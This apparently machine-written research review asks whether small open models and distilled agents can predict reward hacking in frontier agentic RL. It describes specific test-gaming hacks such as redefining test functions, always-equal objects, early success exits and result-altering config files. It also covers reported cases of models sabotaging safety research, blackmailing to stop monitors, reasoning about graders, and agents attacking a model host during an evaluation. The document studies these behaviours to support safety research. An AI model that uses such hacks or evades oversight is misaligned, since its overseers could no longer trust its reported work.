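# Small open models and distilled agents as stand-ins for frontier agentic training

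## What are the stand-ins, and what would it mean for one to predict frontier training?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Many now also act as agents that write and run code, search files and operate other software over many steps. The companies with the most capable models, called frontier models, train these agents partly by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and is adjusted to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Safety researchers want to know which bad habits this training produces, but most of them work outside these companies and cannot observe it. They therefore experiment on open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. Some researchers run RL on a small open model, while others train an open model to imitate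 recordings of a frontier agent at work. In both cases the open model is a stand-in for a frontier model, and how useful it is depends on how much of what researchers find also holds for the frontier model.

To find out how a frontier model came to behave as it does, a researcher would need much more than the ability to question it through its maker's website. In July 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own), listed what is needed: copies of the model from intermediate points in training, the tasks, the recorded attempts, the reward signals, the example data, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo wants third parties to examine such material as a standard part of frontier safety. A finished model's weights are not enough, because nobody can reproduce the training from end to end without the data and the code,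 as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, add that most of the recent cases of this kind of misbehaviour were discovered after the fact, in models too large, costly and secret for outsiders to retrain.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Agentic reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on multi-step tasks using tools. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. The model reads and edits files, runs commands, reads the output, and continues until it declares the task finished. One complete attempt, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the environment's responses, is called a rollout or trajectory. An automatic check then scores the rollout, often by running tests on the program. The training procedure collects many rollouts, adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring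 ones more likely, and repeats the process with the adjusted model. Each adjustment is a training step.

The proxy reward is the score that training uses. The true reward measures whether the model did the intended task, which here means whether the program works. If the model rewrites the failing test so that it always passes, it earns a perfect proxy reward, but the bug is still there. Earning the proxy reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Because RL strengthens whatever scores well, a hack that the model rarely tries at first can become a habit.

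To measure hacking, researchers need tasks where they know both the true reward and the proxy. Çağatan and Zhao used small text-based grid worlds with one reward that the agent observes and another hidden from it. In one grid, GPT-5-mini, a commercial OpenAI model tested without further training, took the short route through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. It earned 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one, each with a maximum of about 40. Another design uses tests that contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measured hacking this way, on altered programming problems from the ImpossibleBench benchmark.

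Even a hidden reward can mislead. On a grid that tests whether an agent resists interruption, the open model Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached roughly the maximum hidden score, so it appeared to behave well. But its recorded reasoning showed that it had walked into the shutdown tile after mistaking it for an object to collect.

### The two stand-ins

The first stand-in is a small open model that researchers train with RL themselves. "Small" usually means between 7 and 70 billion parameters, though some experiments use smaller models. Çağatan and Zhao, for example, trained four sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion. *It's Just a Small Weapon* describes a set-up nearer to frontier practice, in which researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, using multi-turn agentic RL in coding environments with known loopholes. Training the model themselves lets researchers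 watch the whole course of learning, change one thing, and rerun the experiment with several random seeds.

The second stand-in is a distilled agent, which can be trained without ever earning a reward. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. When the examples come from a stronger model, the process is called distillation, the stronger model is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. To make a distilled agent, researchers record a frontier agent's trajectories and fine-tune an open model on them. RL has already shaped the teacher, so the student may pick up some of the results without going through RL itself. But the student learns off-policy, from another model's attempts, whereas a model in RL learns on-policy, from its own attempts, including any hacks it finds.

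One measurement gives an idea of how much that matters. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with SFT on synthetic examples, then with RL on a puzzle-like coding task. On HumanEval, a separate set of short programming problems, the model's hacking rate was 3% after the SFT and 17% after the RL. Someone who measured only after the SFT would have thought the model hacked very little. The examples were not recordings of a frontier agent, so this is evidence about imitation in general and only indirectly about distilled agents.

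Both practices draw on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed deliberately creating models with dangerous faults to learn what causes the faults and what removes them. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) explains the term, which comes from biology, as the idea of a "controlled stand-in". Two well-known Anthropic papers, *Sleeper Agents* and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, followed under this agenda, and Hubinger discussed them in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). A small model trained with ordinary RL to see what happens is a stand-in but not a model organism, because the researcher has not set out to make it misbehave.

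Hubinger and colleagues also ranked demonstrations by realism. At the lowest grade, a model misbehaves because someone trained or prompted it to, which proves only that it can. At the next grade, the behaviour arises in a set-up that favours it, for instance one where the hack is easy to find. Above that, it arises in normal training. At the highest grade, it arises even though the developers designed the training to discourage it, and such a demonstration starts to be evidence about how likely the failure is in practice. One commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* doubted that the early grades are strong evidence of how things go "in the wild", but accepted the later ones as reasonable evidence. Unlike biologists, who can eventually check a result from mice against people, outside researchers can seldom check a small training run against the frontier run it represents, so they have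 to argue for the likeness from the details of the set-up.

### What separates a stand-in from its target

Six differences matter most.

| Difference from frontier training | Small open model trained with RL | Open model fine-tuned on frontier trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually far smaller | Usually far smaller than its teacher |
| Starting model | A public model, sometimes with its developer's own RL already behind it | The same |
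| Amount of RL | Often a few hundred steps | None, unless researchers add some afterwards |
| Variety and realism of environments | Often one family of tasks, sometimes with a deliberate loophole | Only the tasks in the recordings |
| Steps per task | Often few, because long rollouts cost more | As many as the recordings contain, though the student only copies them |
| Other safety training | Whatever the public model already had | The same, plus whatever shows in the teacher's behaviour |

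The choice of starting model affects what an experiment can show. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses models from late 2024 because they were the last instruction-tuned generation before RL on automatically checkable tasks became a standard part of training. A newer open model may already have learned hacks, or learned to avoid them, from its developer's RL, so an experimenter who sees hacking emerge cannot tell how much of it was there before. An older model makes for a cleaner experiment but resembles today's frontier models less.

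Cost explains several of the other rows. The runs in *From Rebound to Remedy* lasted 200 steps. To limit expense, Çağatan and Zhao capped each evaluation episode at 50 steps and, at their largest model size, ran three seeds on only two of their four environments. The number of training steps is also a rough measure of how much RL a model has had. Many recipes include a KL penalty, which holds the trained model close to its starting point, and a long run with a strong penalty may change the model less than a short run without one.

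Researchers could in principle shrink every difference in the table except size, given enough money and enough information from the companies. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a law requiring any company that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog" as well, with between 0.5% and 5% of the parameters and the same training data and objectives. They put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog at $92,759. Such a law would remove much of the doubt about the starting model. It would do less to reduce the doubt about agentic RL, because under their definition the analog gets its post-training (the later stages, after the model has learned from general text) by distillation from the frontier model. The analog would be a very good distilled agent, but it would still have learned its behaviour by copying the frontier model.

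### Five claims of rising strength

"Predict" can mean several things, and a stand-in that is useless for one kind of prediction may serve well for another. Write *h*(*c*, *t*) for the share of rollouts that hack under training conditions *c* after *t* steps. A result from a stand-in might support any of these claims about frontier training:

1. **Occurrence.** The behaviour can occur: *h* is above zero for some realistic *c* and *t*.
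2. **Direction.** A given change, from *c* to *c′*, moves *h* the same way in the frontier model as in the stand-in.
3. **Order.** Several conditions rank in the same order, from the most hacking to the least.
4. **Time.** The behaviour appears at a predictable point. The usual marker is onset, the first training step at which at least half of rollouts hack.
5. **Rate.** The value of *h* itself carries over, either unchanged or by a known formula.

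Suppose three training recipes produce hacking in 2%, 10% and 40% of a small model's rollouts, and in 30%, 70% and 95% of a frontier model's. The order is the same in both, so a developer could use the small model to choose the recipe that produces the least hacking. But a developer who used the small model's rates as estimates for the frontier model would underestimate hacking under the mildest recipe by a factor of fifteen. A small model can also fail to predict the direction of an effect. For example, an instruction to leave the tests alone may have no effect on a model too weak to follow it reliably, but a large effect on a model that can.

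Published results already fall at different points on this scale. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek's V3 with its sibling R1-Zero on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had RL post-training, hacked substantially more often. This supports a claim about the direction of RL's effect, but only from one pair of models. *SimHack* (2026) presents a method for forecasting hacking before an RL run begins. It tested changes to model size, number of rollouts, learning rate and prompt order, one at a time, and the simulation captured both the shifts in onset and the relative order of the recipes. The paper recommends the simulation for those two purposes but says it is not an exact surrogate for a full run, which amounts to claiming that it predicts order and time but not rate.

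*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results from weaker models improve predictions of how SFT will change stronger ones. It studied emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow fault. Three frontier models forecast whether fine-tuning a target model on a given dataset would make a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy, significantly more common. When they were also given a table of the same dataset's effects on weaker models, their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a failure that emerged than to one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table.

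That is real but modest information about direction. A different forecaster, which scored the dataset's contents without using results from other models trained on it, reached 0.801. Among their twelve weaker models, Chen and colleagues found that the dataset explained 33% of the variation in whether failures emerged, the model 19% and the type of failure 8%. The remaining 40% reflects particular combinations of model and dataset, along with some measurement noise. To the extent that it isn't noise, one model's reaction to a dataset is a poor guide to another's. The experiments used 1,000-example datasets and multiple-choice tests, with no RL. The "stronger" target models, including GPT-4.1, were weaker than the models making the forecasts.

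### Does safety research need frontier models?

The technical question reflects an older disagreement about whether safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that it does. According to the paper, large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow, and the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level. The paper also argues that some safety methods work only on large models, giving as examples debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from critiques based on written principles. It adds that researchers need to see how methods change with scale, and that if large models turn out to be dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *The Checklist* that the company's safety work depends in large part on its access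 to frontier technology.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells frontier models, and it conceded that this kind of research might speed up the deployment of dangerous systems. But thresholds of the sort it describes do exist. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2023 that Claude and GPT-4 could mostly give a clear explanation of deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training so that it can pursue another goal later), while the previous generation mostly could not. A small model of that time would have been useless for experiments on the topic, but a small open model of 2026 may be able to do what only the largest could do in 2023.

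Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the company Martian, argue instead that findings from small models transfer reliably to frontier ones, because models of different sizes come to represent the world in similar ways and because capabilities grow smoothly with scale. Their main evidence comes from experiments with steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract to change its behaviour. In one experiment, a vector from a half-billion-parameter model was transferred to models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the rate of a planted fault from nearly 100% of trials to under 5%. In another, vectors from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters worked in a model of 8 billion. The two experiments together cost under $80 in computing time. Neither used a model near the frontier, and both tested whether a repair carries over to a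 larger model, not whether RL would produce the same fault there.

Others defend open models on methodological grounds. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or studying their internals, and that better reported performance alone is not a reason to prefer one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise counts independent replication among the benefits of open release. These arguments give good reason to trust a result about an open model, but they don't establish whether the same result holds for a closed one.

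Anthropic's argument about thresholds applies most strongly against treating a clean result from a stand-in as reassurance, or using the small model's rate of a behavior to estimate the frontier model's. It is a much weaker objection to inferring that a behavior seen in a stand-in can also occur in a frontier model. If a 14-billion-parameter model can find a hack, a far more capable one presumably can too. Whether the larger model goes on to use the hack depends on its own training, and evidence about that has to come from the companies that train it and the outsiders who test the finished model.

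## What has been reported from reinforcement learning at the frontier?

Most of the public evidence about reward hacking in frontier RL comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have observed models learning to hack. Anthropic also found that a model that had learned to hack later sabotaged safety research, whereas OpenAI has looked for broad misalignment in its RL models and found little or none. Anyone using a small model to predict frontier training therefore needs to specify which frontier result it is meant to predict.

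### Hacks in OpenAI's coding runs

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied the chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) of models learning to program through RL, and found models planning hacks in plain English. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces several excerpts. In one, the model considers making a verification function return "true" for any input. In another, it notices that the tests only call the program and check its return value, so it plans to recognise the test's empty input and report success without doing the work.

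*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) gives hacking rates for one of these models, a member of the o3-mini family. The grader did not detect when the model altered the unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program), and by the end of RL the model was hacking about 80% of the time. A second copy, trained on the same mix of programming tasks with a stricter grader, attempted hacks close to 0% of the time at the same training step. Because only the grader differed, this is unusually clean evidence that the weaker grader increased hacking. A small open model that failed to show the same contrast would be hard to defend as a stand-in for this run.

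The researchers then checked whether hacking had made the model worse in other ways. Both copies scored 0% on their main test for emergent misalignment. Suspecting subtler effects, they ran three more tests. The first measured how often the model confidently answered questions that required a tool it lacked. The second gave the model a goal, such as making a program run faster, that was easier to reach by removing safety checks. The third used questions about events after the model's training data ended. The hacking copy did substantially worse than the other on the first two tests but not on the third. During RL, deception about tools rose in the hacking copy and fell in the other.

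Finished models also hack, even after whatever safety training the developer adds. Rogero reprints a small experiment from June 2025 by METR, which evaluates frontier models. The hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, 70% with "Please do not reward hack" added, and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. Some of the variation may be noise, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the hacking.

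### Anthropic's production environments

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported much broader consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They asked whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also behaves worse in situations unrelated to programming. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the pipeline for open models at the UK AI Security Institute and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

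First, the model had to know about the hacks. MacDiarmid and colleagues arranged this in two ways. In one version they used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which plants knowledge by training a model on invented documents, in this case documents that describe reward hacks. They mixed these with ordinary training text in various proportions. In the other version they put hints about the hacks in the prompt. The SDF models also had a short warm-up on coding transcripts from an earlier production run. Both versions then went through RL in coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its real products, and which were open to three hacks:

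- The program exits with a code that signals success before any test has run.
- The program returns an object that claims to be equal to whatever the test compares it with.
- The model adds a configuration file that the testing software loads automatically, and uses it to change the reported results.

All three work on almost any problem, and a model can use them without understanding the task, so once it has found one, RL can strengthen a simple and reliable habit.

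Finally, the researchers gave the trained models six misalignment evaluations. Some were sets of questions, including some about the model's goals and some from the original work on emergent misalignment by Jan Betley and colleagues. Others gave the model a chance to act. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes adapted versions of two of these. In "monitor disruption", the model learns that a system that can detect misalignment will soon be deployed, and it has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In "frame colleague", the model is a trading assistant that discovers its role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence.

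The models that had learned to hack did worse across these tests. Rogero summarises the effect as a drastic increase in deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research, and Jose and Stastny add cooperation with malicious actors to the list. Training on human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. An outsider who judged the resulting model by chatting with it would have missed the problem. (Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable prevented most of the spread.)

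The malign generalisation score, a common summary of these results, is an average over the six evaluations. A model that misbehaves in 60% of trials on one evaluation and never on the other five scores 10%, and so does a model that misbehaves in 10% of trials on each of the six. Only the second is broadly misaligned in the ordinary sense. Comparing a stand-in with Claude on the average alone could therefore make different patterns of misbehaviour look the same.

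Unlike most outside studies, the experiment used real environments. But the knowledge of the hacks was planted, so we can learn little from it about how often a frontier model would find them unaided. On Hubinger and colleagues' scale of realism, it belongs with set-ups that favour the misbehaviour, one grade below those where it arises in normal training.

A second worry is that planted documents about reward hacking may also teach the model what sort of AI does it. According to Golechha and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that SDF alone, before any RL, did not raise the malign generalisation score. But Jose and Stastny report that one set of documents, written to link hacking with misalignment, affected the model's initial misalignment until the researchers diluted it to 1% of the training text. Even documents that leave the score unchanged might shape what the model concludes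 about itself once RL has rewarded it for hacking. The prompted version avoids this problem, but it tells the model outright which hacks exist.

Golechha and colleagues point out that documents about reward hacking could easily get into a model's ordinary training text, and may already have. If so, a frontier model might start RL knowing roughly what Anthropic's SDF models knew from planted documents.

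### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI researchers looked for similar effects in o3, one of the company's reasoning models. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya described the results in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog in March 2026. They examined models from part of o3's RL for capabilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will score or oversee the model's behaviour, when the task has not supplied that information. For example, a model asked to fix a bug is metagaming if it reasons about which hidden tests will run on its answer.

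Metagaming became more common over this stretch of training, on both capability and alignment tests. On a narrower measure, the model's rate of remarking that it seemed to be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although the RL had included no alignment environments. Apollo Research and OpenAI first reported this figure in September 2025. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply started calling everything an alignment test. It also had not become significantly better at telling real tasks from tests when asked afterwards. It seems to have become more likely to bring up the possibility that it was being tested.

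Reasoning about being evaluated was also sensitive to incentives. In one test, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above a certain threshold. This reasoning increased over training in that version, but not in one where scoring *below* the threshold would prevent deployment. Longer reasoning does not explain the general rise either, since metagaming also grew in a task where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

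The comparison with Anthropic's result comes from a smaller part of the study, in which the researchers ran two of MacDiarmid and colleagues' evaluations, the questions about goals and those from Betley and colleagues. They found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning, and did not find the model taking on a misaligned persona such as the "bad boy" character OpenAI had seen in its earlier work on emergent misalignment. However, o3 often took misaligned actions in the alignment tests, and in many of them the rate either rose over the RL the researchers studied or stayed about as high as before.

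Reasoning about a grader is weaker evidence than acting on its preferences. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore tested whether o3's behaviour would follow a change in what it believed the grader wanted. They took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from a particular point in training) and used SDF to make two versions of it. One version learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style, *f*, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other version learned the reverse. The difference between them is the grader gap:

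grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the developer does not) − (rate of *f* when the developer wants *f* and the grader does not)

If the first version uses style *f* in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero. The gap tended to grow across successive checkpoints of o3's capabilities RL, while the corresponding gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively flat.

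The effect also appeared outside coding style, in a test where the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. Whether the late checkpoint behaved honestly depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completion, while this belief made only a small difference for the early checkpoint. This study and the metagaming report both draw on o3's capabilities training, so neither independently confirms the other. But Højmark and colleagues also cite related findings from Anthropic. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. The card for Fable 5, a later Claude model, reports that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for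 reward.

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This is consistent with models being preoccupied with their graders, but the attack happened during an evaluation and does not show which training produced the behaviour.

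### No single target

| Frontier model | How it learned to hack | Hacking during RL | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or prompts described three hacks, then RL in production environments | The model learned to hack | Yes, including sabotage of safety research |
| A model in the o3-mini family, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | RL with a grader that missed altered tests | About 80% by the end | 0% on the main test, but more deception about tools and more sabotage of oversight |
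| o3, in OpenAI's metagaming report | It mostly did not, in part of its ordinary capabilities RL | Successful hacks stayed very rare | None on the two tests borrowed from Anthropic |

The two companies' findings in the first and last rows are compatible. Anthropic's claim is about models that RL has rewarded for hacking, and o3 hardly ever hacked successfully during the training in question. Finding no broad misalignment in o3 is what one would expect if successful hacking is the cause.

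The o3-mini result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, because the model hacked most of the time and still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Anthropic's documents or prompts may have linked hacking with bad character in a way that OpenAI's training did not, or the models may have learned different associations with hacking earlier in training. The difference could also come from the tests, since a test made up mostly of questions could miss misbehaviour that a test of actions would find. The o3-mini model did sabotage oversight more often, and Anthropic found that human feedback could remove misbehaviour from conversation while leaving it in complex tasks. No published frontier experiment separates these explanations.

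Even a single model's training can contain more than one target for a small model to match. OpenAI's metagaming report compares the late RL checkpoint of o3 with the released version. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the checkpoint to 0.7% at release, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A small model might match the RL checkpoint closely and the released model badly, or the reverse. Even the large fall in the log test is ambiguous, because the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for its behaviour or had stopped writing down the old ones.

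This makes it too easy to claim success for a stand-in. A small model that learns to hack and becomes broadly misaligned resembles Claude, one that learns to hack but stays mostly well behaved resembles o3-mini, and one that barely hacks and merely talks about its grader could be said to resemble o3. Since any of these outcomes could be counted as a match, a researcher should name the frontier run, the stage of training and the evaluation to compare against before looking at the small model's results.

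### What the companies leave out

Neither company has published the number of parameters in these models, the amount of computing power used for their RL, or the full set of environments, so outsiders cannot reproduce the runs from what has been reported. Golechha and colleagues write that they do not know the details of Anthropic's environments or post-training and have no access to Claude's weights. When an open model behaves differently from Claude, size is therefore only one of several possible reasons, and nobody outside Anthropic can hold the others fixed.

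Even the evaluations do not transfer fully to open models. Golechha and colleagues found that the original grading was sometimes specific to Claude and marked some confused or garbled answers from open models as misaligned. They sensibly replaced it with a stricter grader, but this means that rates from their models are not directly comparable with those in Anthropic's paper.

Unpublished runs also make it hard to tell how often RL produces broad misalignment. Suppose a company tries 20 training set-ups, each with a one-in-ten chance of producing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A paper about one that produced misalignment could be accurate and still mislead readers about how often the effect occurs. But a company that sells models also has reasons to withhold its worst results. Without knowing how many runs each company tried, outsiders cannot tell whether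 the published results make frontier RL look more or less dangerous than it is.

Independent investigations help, but the developer sets limits on them. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the resulting report, although the investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. For research on RL, the larger gap was that the investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. Rogero, citing a presentation by OpenAI staff, writes that models had been exploiting an internal software system for over two months before the company noticed in early July, and that training continued afterwards. If RL rewarded that behaviour, it may partly explain the later attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging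 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked for investigations that try to trace misbehaviour to particular RL runs, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of agents with RL, discloses more than this. It describes 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code, all made during the run. The developers had audited the environments before training, but the agents' attempts to earn reward exposed further faults. The report also names some of the open environments concerned. SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and SWE-Gym left the correct solution in the project's version history. With that information, someone could restore the same faults and see whether a small model finds them too.

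For the main frontier results, outsiders can test only some of the claims that a stand-in might support. They can test whether a behaviour seen at the frontier also occurs in a small model, and whether a stricter grader or more RL changes it in the same direction, because OpenAI has published both comparisons. Predictions of when a behaviour appears are harder to test, because checkpoints are labelled "early" and "late" without the amount of training between them. A small model's hacking rate is even harder to check against the frontier, because the rate depends on the environments, which are private.

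## Do small open models discover reward hacks on their own?

RL cannot directly reinforce a hack that never appears in the model's rollouts. Anthropic's researchers addressed this by describing the hacks in documents or prompts. Without such help, discovery depends on how often the model tries a hack and how many attempts it gets.

### The odds of finding a hack

Suppose that each rollout has the same small chance, *p*, of containing a hack that works. The chance that a run of *N* rollouts contains at least one is:

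chance of at least one hack = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A modest experiment might use 32 prompts per training step, 16 rollouts per prompt and 200 steps, which makes 102,400 rollouts. If the hack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each rollout, the chance that it appears at least once in the run is about 64%. If the chance per rollout is 1 in 10 million, that falls to about 1%.

A researcher who sampled 1,000 answers from the model before training would have only about a 1% chance of seeing the first of these hacks. The model would look clean, but it would probably find the hack during RL. Small runs can also miss hacks that large runs find, because they have fewer rollouts. A run a hundred times as long as the modest experiment would have a 64% chance of finding the hack, which the modest experiment almost always misses. Frontier companies can run far more rollouts than an outside researcher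 can.

The formula is only a rough guide. Rollouts count towards *N* only if their task contains the loophole, and *p* differs between tasks and between models, and changes as a model learns. A stronger model may know more tricks, or its developer may have trained it to avoid them.

### Why one success can matter

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It works as follows:

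1. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt. These form a group.
2. The environment scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. This gives each attempt's advantage.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the text of attempts with positive advantages becomes more likely, and the text of attempts with negative advantages less likely.

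For attempt *i* with score *r*ᵢ:

advantage of *i* = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that one attempt out of 16 passes the tests, by hacking, and scores 1 while the other 15 score 0. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the hack gets an advantage of 0.9375 / 0.242, or about 3.9. Each failure gets about −0.26. The advantage of a success shrinks quickly as successes become more common:

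| Successes among 16 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.7 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.9 |
| 0 or 16 | No effect | No effect |

A hack is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems that the model can't otherwise solve. If seven other attempts solve the problem honestly, the hack's advantage is only 1.0, the same as each honest solution's. The size of the reward doesn't affect the advantage, because dividing by the spread cancels it out. A smaller group lowers the advantage of a lone success, to only about 1.7 in a group of four.

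Even with an advantage of 3.9, one update makes the hack only somewhat more likely in later rollouts, because GRPO limits how far a single update can move the model and many recipes add a KL penalty. Training can reinforce the hack again if it appears in those rollouts.

### A loophole in programming exercises

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong and colleagues (2025) tried to get a small model to learn to hack without being told to. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from the programming practice website LeetCode. The model wrote a single answer to each problem, without tools and with its reasoning mode off. Wong and colleagues told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its answer, but not that it could replace this function by defining its own with the same name. They counted an answer as a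 hack only if it passed the model's version of the tests and failed the real ones.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. A casual check could miss a behavior this rare, but each training step used 256 rollouts. At the starting rate, an attempt would appear about once every four steps, with about a 90% chance of at least one in the first ten. The model was therefore almost certain to come across the hack during training, but it was unclear whether RL would reinforce it.

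In every run without a countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the models hacked in about 79% of their answers to new problems. In another 14% they solved the problem but redefined the test function anyway. Models trained the same way without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, so the loophole was the cause.

The trained models had also learned more than one reward hack. Some answers skipped the tests, some checked only the examples in the problem statement, and some included incorrect test cases that matched the model's own incorrect solution. The researchers varied the name of the test function in the final evaluation, so the models had not just memorised one name.

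The model might have misread the mention of run_tests() as a request to write that function. Wong and colleagues tried a prompt explaining that the function checks test cases and raises an error if any fails. The model still learned to hack, but in only about 21% of answers, down from 79% with the original prompt. They take the remaining hacking as support for their reading, and it does show that a clearer prompt doesn't eliminate the behaviour. But the drop is also what one would expect if part of the original behaviour was a misunderstanding. They ran this version only once, so the difference could be chance. The model also learned to hack in a third version, which told it outright that writing its own run_tests() would overwrite the real one.

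The choice of problems also encouraged hacking. The researchers wanted a dataset hard enough to induce it within a reasonable number of steps, so they removed the problems that the model already solved every time. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the rest, so a hack would often have been grouped with few correct honest solutions. Because GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group, including easier problems should weaken the effect. A follow-up paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that including them can reduce hacking. It seems reasonable to conclude that a 4-billion-parameter model can find and adopt a simple hack by itself, but these results don't establish how often it would do so in an environment that wasn't tuned to induce hacking.

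The follow-up also describes two environments outside programming where Qwen3-4B learned to hack. It earned reward through sycophancy in a medical chat and by inventing facts in biographies. With simple baseline prevention methods, hacking rates in these environments ranged from 70% to 100% across seeds.

Others can repeat the original experiment in about three hours on four H200 GPUs. One user of the code wrote on the project's Manifund funding page, *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, that it replicates. Models have hacked less readily in other environments. In *Countdown-Code*, only two of eight models hacked under direct RL, and EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting Qwen 3 models to hack at all was harder than expected.

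### When the model never finds the honest solution

Wong and colleagues' model initially solved some problems honestly and almost never hacked. By contrast, Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters in text grid worlds where the hack is easy to find but the intended behaviour is not. In two of the grids, the observed reward differs from the hidden reward.

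In one of these, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a circuit. It earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. In the other, Absent Supervisor, which is the grid with the hazardous shortcut, the observed reward penalizes taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is present.

The approximate results for the two larger models were:

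| Grid and model | Observed reward before RL | Hidden reward before RL | Observed reward after RL | Hidden reward after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 | −56 | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 | −63 | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 | −23 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 | −29 | 22 | 0 |

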